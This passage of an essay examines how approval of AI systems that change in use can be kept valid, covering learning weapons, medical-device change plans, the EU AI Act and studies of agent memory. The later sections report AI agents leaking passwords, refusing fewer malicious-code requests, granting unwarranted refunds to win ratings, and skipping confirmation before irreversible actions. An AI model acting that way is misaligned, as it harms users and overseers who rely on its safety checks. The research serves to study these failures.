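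Supporters reply that engineers can limit what the weapon does without predicting what situations it will face. In 2018 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended that designers of the most adaptive autonomous systems include, from early in development, software that holds a system to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors" while it operates.

Such a design separates the part that learns from the part that permits. The learning component proposes an action p in situation s. A simple monitor, which does not learn, then checks the proposal against fixed limits. If the proposal is outside them, the monitor substitutes a fallback action d, such as holding fire:

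action = p if (s, p) is in L; otherwise d

If the monitor judges every proposal correctly and the fallback is itself allowed, every action the weapon takes is in L. This holds however the learning component changes, so R ⊆ L follows from the design.

The word "recoverable" matters because a fallback works only if there is still time to carry it out. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and needs 100 metres to turn around. If the monitor checks its position once a second, the drone can cover another 20 metres between checks, so the monitor has to allow at least 120 metres before the edge of the permitted area. Michael Meier, a US military lawyer, adds that a weapon that fails to perform as intended should stop and request instructions from its operator, and that it needs protection against tampering.

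This reply succeeds for limits that a monitor can measure directly, such as position, time and the number of shots. It is much weaker for a rule against firing within 200 metres of civilians, because the monitor needs its own recogniser to find them, and that recogniser can make mistakes and go out of date. The monitor still helps somewhat, because it stays the same and reviewers can test it thoroughly. But a monitor that enforces only an area, a time limit and a maximum of four strikes cannot prevent all four from hitting civilian lorries.

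A monitor also cannot enforce a limit on the error rate, because an error rate cannot be measured from a single action. Suppose an approval allows a weapon to mistake at most one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that a changed version meets this limit, it would have to classify about 30,000 civilian vehicles without mistaking any for a tank, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A computer can run this test quickly on stored images, but a weapon that changed after every engagement would need retesting each time, and old images would not include the farmers' new metal frames.

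### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance, and they rely on tests of this kind. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application.

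The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- A description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It specifies whether software will make the change automatically, and whether devices in different hospitals may change in different ways.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
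- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. By law, the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The 2024 edition also recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

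One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained model that passes the agreed tests can go straight into use. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it needs to submit a new application. This is true even though the model is no worse at its old task, because nobody has agreed how to test the new ability.

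In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but checks the result against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. This too would require a new application, because the authorisation covers the method as well as the change.

In the patient-monitor example, comparing each retrained model with the original device also guards against gradual decline. Suppose the plan allows the detection rate to fall by up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could lower the rate by 20 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to 2 points. A similar rule would stop a weapon from widening its search area by 1 per cent after every mission.

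Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in patients who did not have it. Its developers also compared its results with the previous version's for subgroups of patients. This can reveal a decline in one subgroup that an average would hide. But if each new version is compared with the one before it, a subgroup's results could still decline gradually over several updates.

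Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4 per cent. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. For 28 per cent of the plans, public information lacked at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for, such as how the manufacturer would notify users.

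The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. But manufacturers generally lock AI devices after authorisation and validate each later change, even one within an authorised plan, according to *AEGIS*, an October 2026 article on governing adaptive medical AI. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also cautions that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". The medical experience therefore shows that regulators can approve a range of updates made by people, but it provides little evidence about systems that change themselves.

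Armies could still borrow the method. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough consider the same trick of disguising tanks with tyres. They argue that forces may have to update their weapons within hours, which is too fast for the Army's centralised legal reviews. They also argue that the Army should consider when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

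A change plan could settle that question before the war. It might allow engineers to retrain the recogniser on disguised tanks of listed types if the new version made no more mistakes than the original on a fixed set of civilian vehicles and on recent images from the area. A lawyer would have to review any other change first. The plan would have to be stricter than one for a medical device, because the FDA can ask manufacturers how they would return a device to its previous version, but restoring a weapon's earlier software would not undo a strike.

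### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI systems classed as high-risk, including many medical devices. Before these systems reach the market, providers must put them through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

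Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires providers to design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The office agent's refund notes formed a feedback loop of this kind, although an agent that handles parcels would probably not be high-risk.

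The more precisely the provider has to describe future changes, the more this rule restricts them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail is required. If an assessor accepted a description such as "performance may improve as new data arrive", L would be so vague that almost any change could fit.

A precise description can be too narrow. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome a proposal to add change plans to the EU's medical device law, but object that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and so do not accommodate diagnostic models that learn continuously or agents that consult databases whose contents change. Limits on outputs would answer this objection for some systems, but would not help much with diagnosis, where safety depends on error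 rates that a monitor cannot detect.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for others, including medical devices. The Act also excludes AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover a learning weapon even after those dates.

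### An approved range for an office agent

A company could write a short approved range for its office agent. The draft below marks the parts that software could check without relying on the agent's own account of its work.

| Part of the agent | Change allowed without a new decision | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Facts about orders, forms and customers' stated preferences, each with a source and date, for up to 90 days | Yes for the source, date and deletion; only partly for whether a note is a fact |
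| Use of notes | Notes may change the wording of replies and the order of work | No |
| Refunds | Any pattern of refunds to customers who ticked the refund box, up to £20 each and £200 a day in total | Yes |
| New tools | Small programs that read and reformat files in one folder, without internet or payment access | Yes |
| Model, standing instructions and these limits | None | Yes, by comparison with the approved copy |
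| Refusal of harmful requests | May become stricter but not weaker | Only through repeated tests |

The refund rule would prevent the mistake in the earlier story. The customer who wanted a tracking number did not tick the refund box, so the payment system would reject the refund whatever the agent's notes contained. The daily cap would also limit the agent's payouts to £6,000 in a 30-day month. The company can decide whether to accept that potential loss without guessing what the agent will write in its notes.

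These limits have to be built into the payment system and the computer's access permissions. If they were only in the agent's instructions, the model's memories could outweigh them. Even limits outside the model work only if the agent can't change them, which has to be tested in experiments on agents that rewrite their own code.

The range controls the agent's words much less well than its payments. Suppose the agent learns from its notes that customers stop complaining when it promises delivery by Friday, and begins to promise this to everyone. It stays within the range because it has spent nothing, written no tools and sent only the kind of email it is meant to send. Software could check each promised date against the courier's records, but only if whoever drafted the range had anticipated this mistake.

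## The case for renewing approval as the system changes

Reviewing a system after release lets people see what it has learned, which those who approved it beforehand could only predict. Whoever drafted the office agent's approved range did not think of delivery promises, but a manager who read some of its emails a month later would see that it was promising everyone delivery on Friday, and could stop it. On this view, control is a series of decisions. Each approval lasts only until the next review, and the system stays in use only if someone with the authority to refuse renews the approval.

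### When a changed weapon counts as new

The case for renewing approval can start from the law of war. Article 36 requires states to review "new" weapons without defining "new", and the ICRC's 2006 guide includes modified weapons. Legal scholars who study weapons reviews see no difficulty in also including changes that a weapon makes to its own behaviour, though the guide was presumably written with engineers' changes in mind, such as a new warhead or new software. If the scholars are right, the targeting system that strikes different vehicles by its third month may be a new weapon that the army is using without a review.

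Australia's defence department announced in a 2024 guide that it would extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle, including their time in service. Buchan cites the guide but argues that Article 36 does not require this, because only a material change makes a weapon new. The disagreement matters less for weapons that learn. If a weapon can change materially without anyone deciding to change it, a state has to keep examining it to know whether a review is due, so Buchan's reading would save some legal work but no testing.

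Buchan also holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, for instance because it has joined a new treaty, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

It may be unclear which machine has changed. The UN expert group's final report defined an autonomous weapon by what a combination of weapons and components can do. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, this definition could cover a sensor or an analytical engine merely because it may feed information to such a weapon, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. That reading would help renewal by counting learning in the engine as a change to the weapon, but it would also give reviewers far more to examine.

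### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. These three have a legal duty to review weapons only if that duty has become customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

There is little evidence for such a custom. Buchan notes that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, so most parties probably neglect a duty they have accepted. Among states outside the treaty, only Israel and the United States are known to conduct them. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Türkiye took a similar position in the expert group on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that each state would conduct the legal reviews in paragraph 37 "in accordance with its own obligations",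 and that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled custom.

The ICRC also argues that states must review weapons because the Geneva Conventions and customary law require all states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. A state can hardly do this if it sends weapons into battle without checking whether they can be used lawfully. Buchan largely accepts this argument. The resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only humanitarian law and applies only before a weapon is fielded, not from the first study of it.

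This narrower duty may still suit renewal better than Article 36 does, because it does not depend on the word "new" and a state's responsibility for how its forces fight continues after a weapon enters service. A government with evidence that a weapon had learned to strike civilian lorries could not ignore that evidence and still ensure respect for the law. But the argument is strongest once such evidence exists, and gives less guidance on how often a state must look for it.

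### A review after the fact is too late

In 2021 the lawyers Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described growing support for verification during operation. A state would certify a learning weapon for a limited set of scenarios and admit that its tests were incomplete. The developers would then monitor the weapon in service and report to regulators, who could evaluate it again and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi argue that this would let people detect violations under real conditions and give commanders a way to keep control of the weapon. Commanders would not entrust important tasks to a machine they could not control.

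The legal scholars who discuss this proposal say its review comes too late. Article 36 places the review before fielding, because its purpose is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If lawyers review the weapon only after it has learned, it may already have fought for weeks in a way that nobody reviewed.

Suppose an army reviews a weapon before fielding it, and again on days 30 and 60. On day 12, the weapon starts to classify any vehicle with a long load as towed artillery, so it strikes timber lorries. Reviewers find the error on day 30, and engineers correct it. By then, the weapon has destroyed six timber lorries, one every three days. The first review missed the error because it covered only what the weapon did on day 0.

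The scholars' remedy is for each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Let Rₖ be every behaviour the weapon could show between review k and the one after it. As before, L is every behaviour that people allow. The reviews then cover the weapon's whole service if

Rₖ ⊆ L for every k

Renewing approval applies the condition for approving a range of change to one interval at a time. The condition is easier to meet this way because a month of learning is easier to forecast than a year, and because each review starts from the weapon's current state.

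The interval between approvals should depend on how much the weapon learns, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that. Before fielding, engineers could let several copies of the weapon learn from recordings of earlier fighting. Suppose no copy starts accepting timber lorries as targets until it has learned from 380 vehicles. To leave a margin for error, the reviewers could let the fielded weapon learn from 200, after which the software would stop learning until they approved more.

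At 20 vehicles a day, the second review is due on day 10. The reviewers examine the weapon in its current state, run new copies forward from there, find nothing wrong and allow another 200 vehicles. Then the fighting intensifies, and the weapon encounters 100 vehicles a day and uses up its allowance by day 12. A monthly schedule would have let it keep learning for another 18 days. At the third review, some of the copies begin to accept timber lorries within the next 200 vehicles, so the reviewers refuse to extend the allowance. The weapon can keep operating as it did on day 12, with its learning switched off, or return to an earlier version.

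In this example nobody destroys a timber lorry, but only because the recordings contained some. An enemy trick missing from the recordings could change the weapon in a way that none of the copies had changed. The less the reviewers can predict, the shorter the interval between reviews has to be. In the extreme case, they must approve every change before it takes effect, so the weapon no longer learns in use and people are updating a frozen system. Renewal therefore needs either a freeze or an approved range to cover the time between reviews.

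Late reviews can still stop a harmful change from continuing, and they help commanders meet their separate duty to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military. But they cannot supply the approval that was missing when the weapon fired.

### What makes a new review due

Most current policies require a new check when someone judges a change to be important enough, and few measure what the weapon has learned. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems recommended reviewing significant modifications throughout a weapon's life. In the United States, the January 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to be tested again if it changes after its first operational tests, to confirm that it has kept its safety features. The Congressional Research Service,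 which briefs members of Congress, gives machine learning as an example of such a change. *UK Weapon Reviews*, a 2016 policy document from the UK Ministry of Defence, sets the lowest threshold for a new check.

| Text | What makes a new check due | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | A modification with a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on expected effects | A series of small changes, each judged alone |
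| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | A change after operational testing | A legal problem in a weapon that still passes its safety tests |
| US Army legal review rules | Soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects | A change that no soldier made |
| UK policy, 2016 | Any change in use or capability | A change that nobody has noticed |

The American legal rules are stricter in one respect than the table suggests. McKee and Colclough explain in their Lieber Institute article that another directive, 2311.01, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, and that Directive 3000.09 applies the ordinary review rules to autonomous weapons. The word "substantially" comes from the Army's rule about modifications soldiers make themselves. The Pentagon can decide whether learning counts as a modification under these rules, since no treaty obliges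 it to conduct the reviews.

The chair's switch to the word "material" very probably changed the trigger in the UN draft too. The basic duty to conduct legal reviews also became firmer: in December states "should" conduct them, but Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair had softened other passages to allow for states' differing obligations, and under Türkiye's reading each state keeps the duties it already had.

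In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, the campaign organisation Stop Killer Robots asked for the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" to be removed from the part of the draft that contained the modification clause. The phrase treated testing, training and the review of modifications as good practice rather than legal obligations. Removing it would have had little effect without a binding treaty.

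If a new review is required only when a change is important, finding out whether one is required takes much of the work of a review. Buchan's test has the same weakness. The British rule avoids this problem in principle, because any change in capability triggers a review. But a weapon that adjusts itself after every engagement would then need reviews faster than anyone could conduct them, and officials would soon start deciding which changes were too small to matter.

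All four texts also provide poorly for changes in a weapon's surroundings. If farmers fit metal frames to their tractors, the surroundings change but nobody has modified the weapon. British reviewers might treat a move to a new theatre as a change in use, and the ICRC supports the UN report's call for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". But a weapon that stays in the same area while the traffic around it changes would probably not come up for review.

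### Tyres on tanks

In a scenario from a May 2025 symposium of military lawyers and technical experts, an enemy disguises its tanks with tyres. McKee and Colclough use it to ask how legal review could keep up when the enemy then tries something else, as both sides have done repeatedly in Ukraine.

Suppose the tyres appear on the tanks at dawn and the engineers have retrained the recogniser by noon. If the review takes a week, the army must either use a weapon that cannot recognise the tanks until then, or use one that nobody has reviewed. Waiting is lawful, but soldiers may be killed by the tanks in the meantime, so commanders will be under heavy pressure to skip the review.

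The soldiers might also persuade themselves that no new approval is needed. The weapon's intended use is still to destroy tanks, but its effects may have changed. It might now identify a farm trailer piled with old tyres as a tank. Only a test would show whether the new version strikes such a trailer, so the soldiers cannot apply the Army's criterion until someone has run one.

The Army's National Security Law Division normally conducts these reviews. McKee and Colclough call this central process a "single point of failure" and suggest three ways to speed it up. Lawyers attached to combat units could write preliminary reviews and send them to a higher level for final approval. Commanders in a theatre of war could review some categories themselves, perhaps modifications to a base system that headquarters had already approved. Or headquarters could set up a faster board and use AI to help decide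 which cases to review first.

Buchan's account of who can conduct a review both supports and undermines the first two. Article 36 lets states choose the reviewer, so a commander with a legal adviser may do it. But reviewers must understand the technology well, along with every applicable branch of international law, including human rights law. Buchan doubts that people on the battlefield will always have this knowledge or be able to reach the experts who do.

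The legal question about the tyres is fairly easy, since everyone agrees that tanks are lawful targets and farm trailers normally are not. The theatre's lawyer needs evidence about trailers, and moving the lawyer closer to the front does not produce it. Britain allows lawyers to give urgent reviews orally and provide fuller written advice later, but this saves time on writing, not on testing.

The second proposal seems the most promising if headquarters issues a change plan, including tests, with the original approval. Engineers could then run the noon version through those tests in an hour, and the theatre's lawyer would have results to judge. If the enemy's next tactic is so unusual that the stored tests do not cover it, the decision should go back to headquarters, and the army would have to accept the delay.

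### Access, experts and units that learn differently

In the tyre scenario, a person retrained the recogniser, so the army had one known version to examine. Weapons that learn separately are harder to review, and some will be under water or behind enemy jamming when a review is due. Supporters of renewal can reply that a weapon should stop learning once its allowance runs out, whether or not anyone can reach it. This would keep the approval valid, but the weapon would be unable to keep learning on the long missions where learning was supposed to help.

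Expertise is also scarce. In the British system, one lawyer follows each new technology through its development, a second must sign the review, and the procurement team checks that the lawyers have understood the technology. This careful process suits a few projects at a time. Many states have no procedure for reviewing ordinary weapons, let alone lawyers who could question an engineer about a neural network.

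If an army has 500 weapons that each learn from their own experience, and each needs a review every ten days, its reviewers must do 50 reviews a day. Reviewing a sample would not be enough, because a weapon that spent a month beside a timber yard might be the only one to strike timber lorries. The army could instead pool the weapons' recordings, train one new version and review it before installing it everywhere. One review would then cover all 500, but the weapons would no longer learn individually.

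In 2017, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that researchers were working on systems that would report their own learning throughout their life cycles, so that users could tell when a new legal review might be needed. Reviewers responsible for 500 weapons could then concentrate on the few that had changed most.

Such a report is useful only if it measures change well. The size of the change in the parameters is a poor measure, because a small change can alter what a network recognises and a large one may alter nothing important. A fixed test inside the weapon would be better. Whenever the weapon learned something, it would classify the same stored images with the approved version and the current one, and flag every image on which they disagreed. A flag on an image of a timber lorry would prompt immediate human review. The test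 can detect mistakes only on the kinds of images it includes, and the software that compares the two versions must not learn.

Even a reviewer with good access and plenty of time may not understand the report's findings. Buchan warns that when developers cannot explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". A second review shows that the system has continued to comply so far. It gives somewhat better evidence than the first because it includes results from real use, but some of those results came from versions of the weapon that no longer exist.

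### When AI developers test again

AI developers have also committed to renewing some of their decisions. The leading companies' safety frameworks state which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what protections a model needs before release. Most of the triggers for new tests concern the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, called for a comprehensive new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The policy also required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the six-month rule remains a useful example because it covered abilities that grow without a new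 model. Anthropic based the rule on elapsed time because it had no better measure of those gains.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers more of the system around the model. It applies to new frontier models, unexpectedly capable updates, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It also applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding important features, if the changes mean the earlier safety report no longer applies.

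The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. Developers who sign it must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. Examples include further training, access to more tools, a material change in how the model is built into other systems, and serious incidents. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

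None of these triggers mentions accumulated memory. Launching a memory feature might count as an important new feature under OpenAI's framework, or as a change in how a model is built into systems under the European code. In the earlier formula, M(x, R(x, mem)), the developer would test again if it changed the model M, and perhaps if it redesigned the retrieval step R. But after the launch, mem grows as agents write notes, with no further launch, training run or set date to prompt a new test.

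Measures based on computing power are especially poor at detecting changes made through memory. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The office agent's six months of notes involved no training, so it would stay below that threshold however much the notes changed the refunds it gave.

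The developer would also struggle to conduct this renewal. It may have millions of customers, each with a different store of notes, some of them private and some kept on the customers' own machines. This is the problem of the 500 weapons on a much larger scale. As part of a six-month update, the developer could test the model with a selection of long-used memories. This would reveal common problems but would not be enough to approve any particular customer's agent.

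The company that uses the office agent could do that itself. It can keep a copy of the agent from release day and, once a month, give both versions the same 50 requests with the payment system disconnected. A manager would read the answers that differ and decide whether to keep the notes that caused the differences. But the manager would need to know which requests to include. The refund note in the earlier story would go unnoticed if none of the 50 requests were about a late parcel. An army would find such a test harder to run, because a strike is harder to replay than an office request.

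## Does accumulated memory change behaviour that was tested?

Since September 2025, several research groups have tested whether agents that do only ordinary work stay as safe as they were at release. In most of their experiments, the agents became less safe. The size of the decline depends heavily on how an agent stores and searches its memory. If ordinary use left safety unchanged, one approval could last as long as the model, and a manager would not need to replay old requests every month.

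### Counting violations over time misleads

Counting an agent's unsafe acts over months of work does not reveal whether memory changed its behaviour, as *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of violations, such as leaked private information and promises the agent had no authority to make, climbed over the period, but it also climbed for an agent without memory.

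A running total can only go up, so its rise alone proves little. The emails also changed as Enron approached collapse. More were arriving and their subjects were growing more sensitive, so any agent would have had more chances to leak something. A company whose office agent made more mistakes in its sixth month would have the same difficulty identifying the cause, because both the agent's notes and its work would have changed since release.

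### Fixed probes and read-only memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues solved this by running the same set of test messages, which they call probes, each time and changing only the agent's memory. To test the agent after 200 interactions, they reset it, replayed the first 200 messages so that it built up its memory as usual, and ran every probe against that memory in read-only mode. The agent stored nothing from the probes, so one probe could not influence the next. They repeated this at 400 interactions, 600 and so on. Because the probes never changed, a shift in the incoming email could not explain a change in the results.

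They also ran each probe through the same model without memory. In the earlier notation, they compared M(x, R(x, mem)) with the model's response to x alone. They counted a memory-induced violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. The violation rate after ℓ interactions is then

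q(ℓ) = memory-induced violations ÷ number of probes

In one example, an agent processes two emails, one giving employee A £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving employee B £25,000. Its memory software merges them into a summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When employee C asks what to expect, the agent replies that C will receive £20,000, a figure that nobody had promised and neither email contains.

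The measure counts replies that memory made unsafe and ignores any that memory made safe. When the memory is empty, the two runs differ only by chance, so the rate starts near zero and can only rise. A rise is therefore weak evidence by itself. The size of the rise is more informative, as is whether memory makes more replies unsafe than safe.

### Eight memory designs for an office assistant

Besides the Enron mail, the researchers used two invented workplaces with about 4,000 messages each: a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and a university registrar's office over six semesters. They compared eight memory designs, running 40 probes at a checkpoint every 200 interactions.

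Designs that search the whole history for anything similar in meaning did worst. In the invented workplaces, their rates reached about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. A design that favours recent exchanges mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, even as the history grew. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in much the same order.

A broad search finds more material that the agent can misuse. Suppose a patient with diabetes asks a medical practice's agent about medication, and the agent retrieves detailed notes on another patient with diabetes. Because the notes closely match the question, the agent copies some of them into its reply and reveals the other patient's treatment. Summaries add to the danger because they can merge facts about different people into a claim that no single message supports, as in the severance case.

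To test whether order mattered, the researchers shuffled the messages before the agent read them, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend mostly remained, although the rate for a design that arranges memories in a tree fell substantially under the full shuffle. The content of an agent's memory therefore seems to matter more than the order in which the agent stored it. This helps anyone who has to approve an agent, because a tester can fill its memory with six months of plausible work before testing it, without needing the exact sequence of a customer's first six months, which no one can predict.

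The reported rates are probably too high. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the replies. People who checked 855 pairs of replies agreed with only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the model had flagged, and found none it had missed. If those pairs are representative, a measured rate of 0.4 means a true rate of about 0.2. For the registrar's office, where only 29 per cent of the flags were right, the true rate would be even lower.

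Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors inflate the rate equally at every checkpoint and so cannot create a rising trend. That is doubtful for at least one kind of error. The judge sometimes wrongly flagged an agent for telling a student their own results. This can happen only once the results are in memory, so the error should become more common as the memory fills.

The human check is also better evidence than the rates, because it counts unsafe replies both with and without memory. People rated 177 of the 855 replies with memory as unsafe, compared with 83 of the 855 without it. In this sample, memory roughly doubled the number of unsafe replies, even after allowing for any it prevented.

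### Harmless notes and leaked passwords

The same team tested coding agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with a method that needs no judge. They planted unique strings as passwords and recorded a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. The 20 probes were routine jobs for which the agent had earlier written itself a note. One job was to check that a service was running, and following the note exposed a password.

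The researchers kept the note for each job the same and varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated developer conversation around it in memory, from none to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Violations became more frequent with longer memories in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 deteriorated most and Claude Opus 4.6 least. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw (two leaks in 20 probes) but reached 0.30 on SecLaw (six in 20). A single comparison based on 20 probes is unreliable, but increases in all seven combinations are hard to attribute to chance. None of the agents pointed out that it was exposing a password.

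Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose their influence in a long input, and that routine talk of settings and services makes passwords seem ordinary. Length alone might also explain some of the rise. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' inputs with up to 200,000 tokens of other text and found that some models refused more harmful requests and others fewer. Whatever the cause, an approval test run on an empty memory can miss leaks that appear after a few weeks of harmless work.

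### Experience that weakens refusals

Shao and colleagues tested whether experience changes which requests an agent refuses. They had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds. After each attempt, the agent distilled strategies for later use. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write malicious programs before it had any experience, and 54.4 per cent afterwards, when the strategies were included in its input.

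The test has 160 requests, so refusals fell from 159 to 87. The number of requests on which the agent actually produced what the attacker wanted rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's parameters were the same throughout, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. (The same researchers also saw safety decline when agents retrained themselves, built tools or rearranged their workflows.)

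In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience of harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On a test of harmful browser requests, the share carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether the longer input caused the increase, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38 per cent for GPT-4o and 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which indicates that the content of the experience caused nearly all of the increase.

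Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' notes on successful tasks, which describe how to get things done but almost never when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents even less safe, although each note was harmless.

Part of the increase reflects greater skill more than greater willingness. In tests with a simulated household robot, between 18 and 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. An approval that relied on those failures would have seemed sound at release, but it was weak from the start.

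### Shortcuts that once earned good ratings

Memory can also mislead an agent when nobody asks for anything harmful. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and their ratings, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. In the medical example, calm reassurance had been rated highly. When a user then reported having been shot, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models of 2025, agents took the unsafe shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with the histories and in none without them.

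The refund example comes from a simulation of 100 customer conversations. The researchers tested the agent on the same ten queries after every ten conversations, and it stayed stable until the check at round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This was a single simulated run with ten queries, but if real agents behave like this, a review that finds no change at round 50 gives little assurance about round 60.

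Unsafe shortcuts fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent when the agent was told that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

The researchers wrote the 40 histories themselves and built a tempting shortcut into each, so the results show what such a memory can do to an agent, but not whether agents would form one on their own. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let newer models write their own notes. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. One model wrote in its notes that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

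In later sessions, the agents faced high-stakes tasks in which they should check with the user or run a safety check before doing something irreversible. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step less than 1 per cent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of trials and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues separate two errors behind this. Let s(H) be the situations that the user's original instruction covered, and s(m) the situations that the agent's note covers. A faithful note satisfies

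s(m) ⊆ s(H)

Of 599 notes, 93 per cent were broader than the instruction and so failed this condition. Better notes would not solve the whole problem, because the two models still skipped checks in 10 to 60 per cent of trials when the researchers gave agents the raw transcript of the user's words. These agents drew a broad rule from a narrow instruction when they acted.

The experiment makes the failure easier to trigger than it would be in many products. The researchers chose every later task so that the old instruction did not apply, and their software loaded the note automatically. A product that searches its memory for relevant notes might not find one about to-do files when the user asks for a payment.

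### Lost facts and outdated habits

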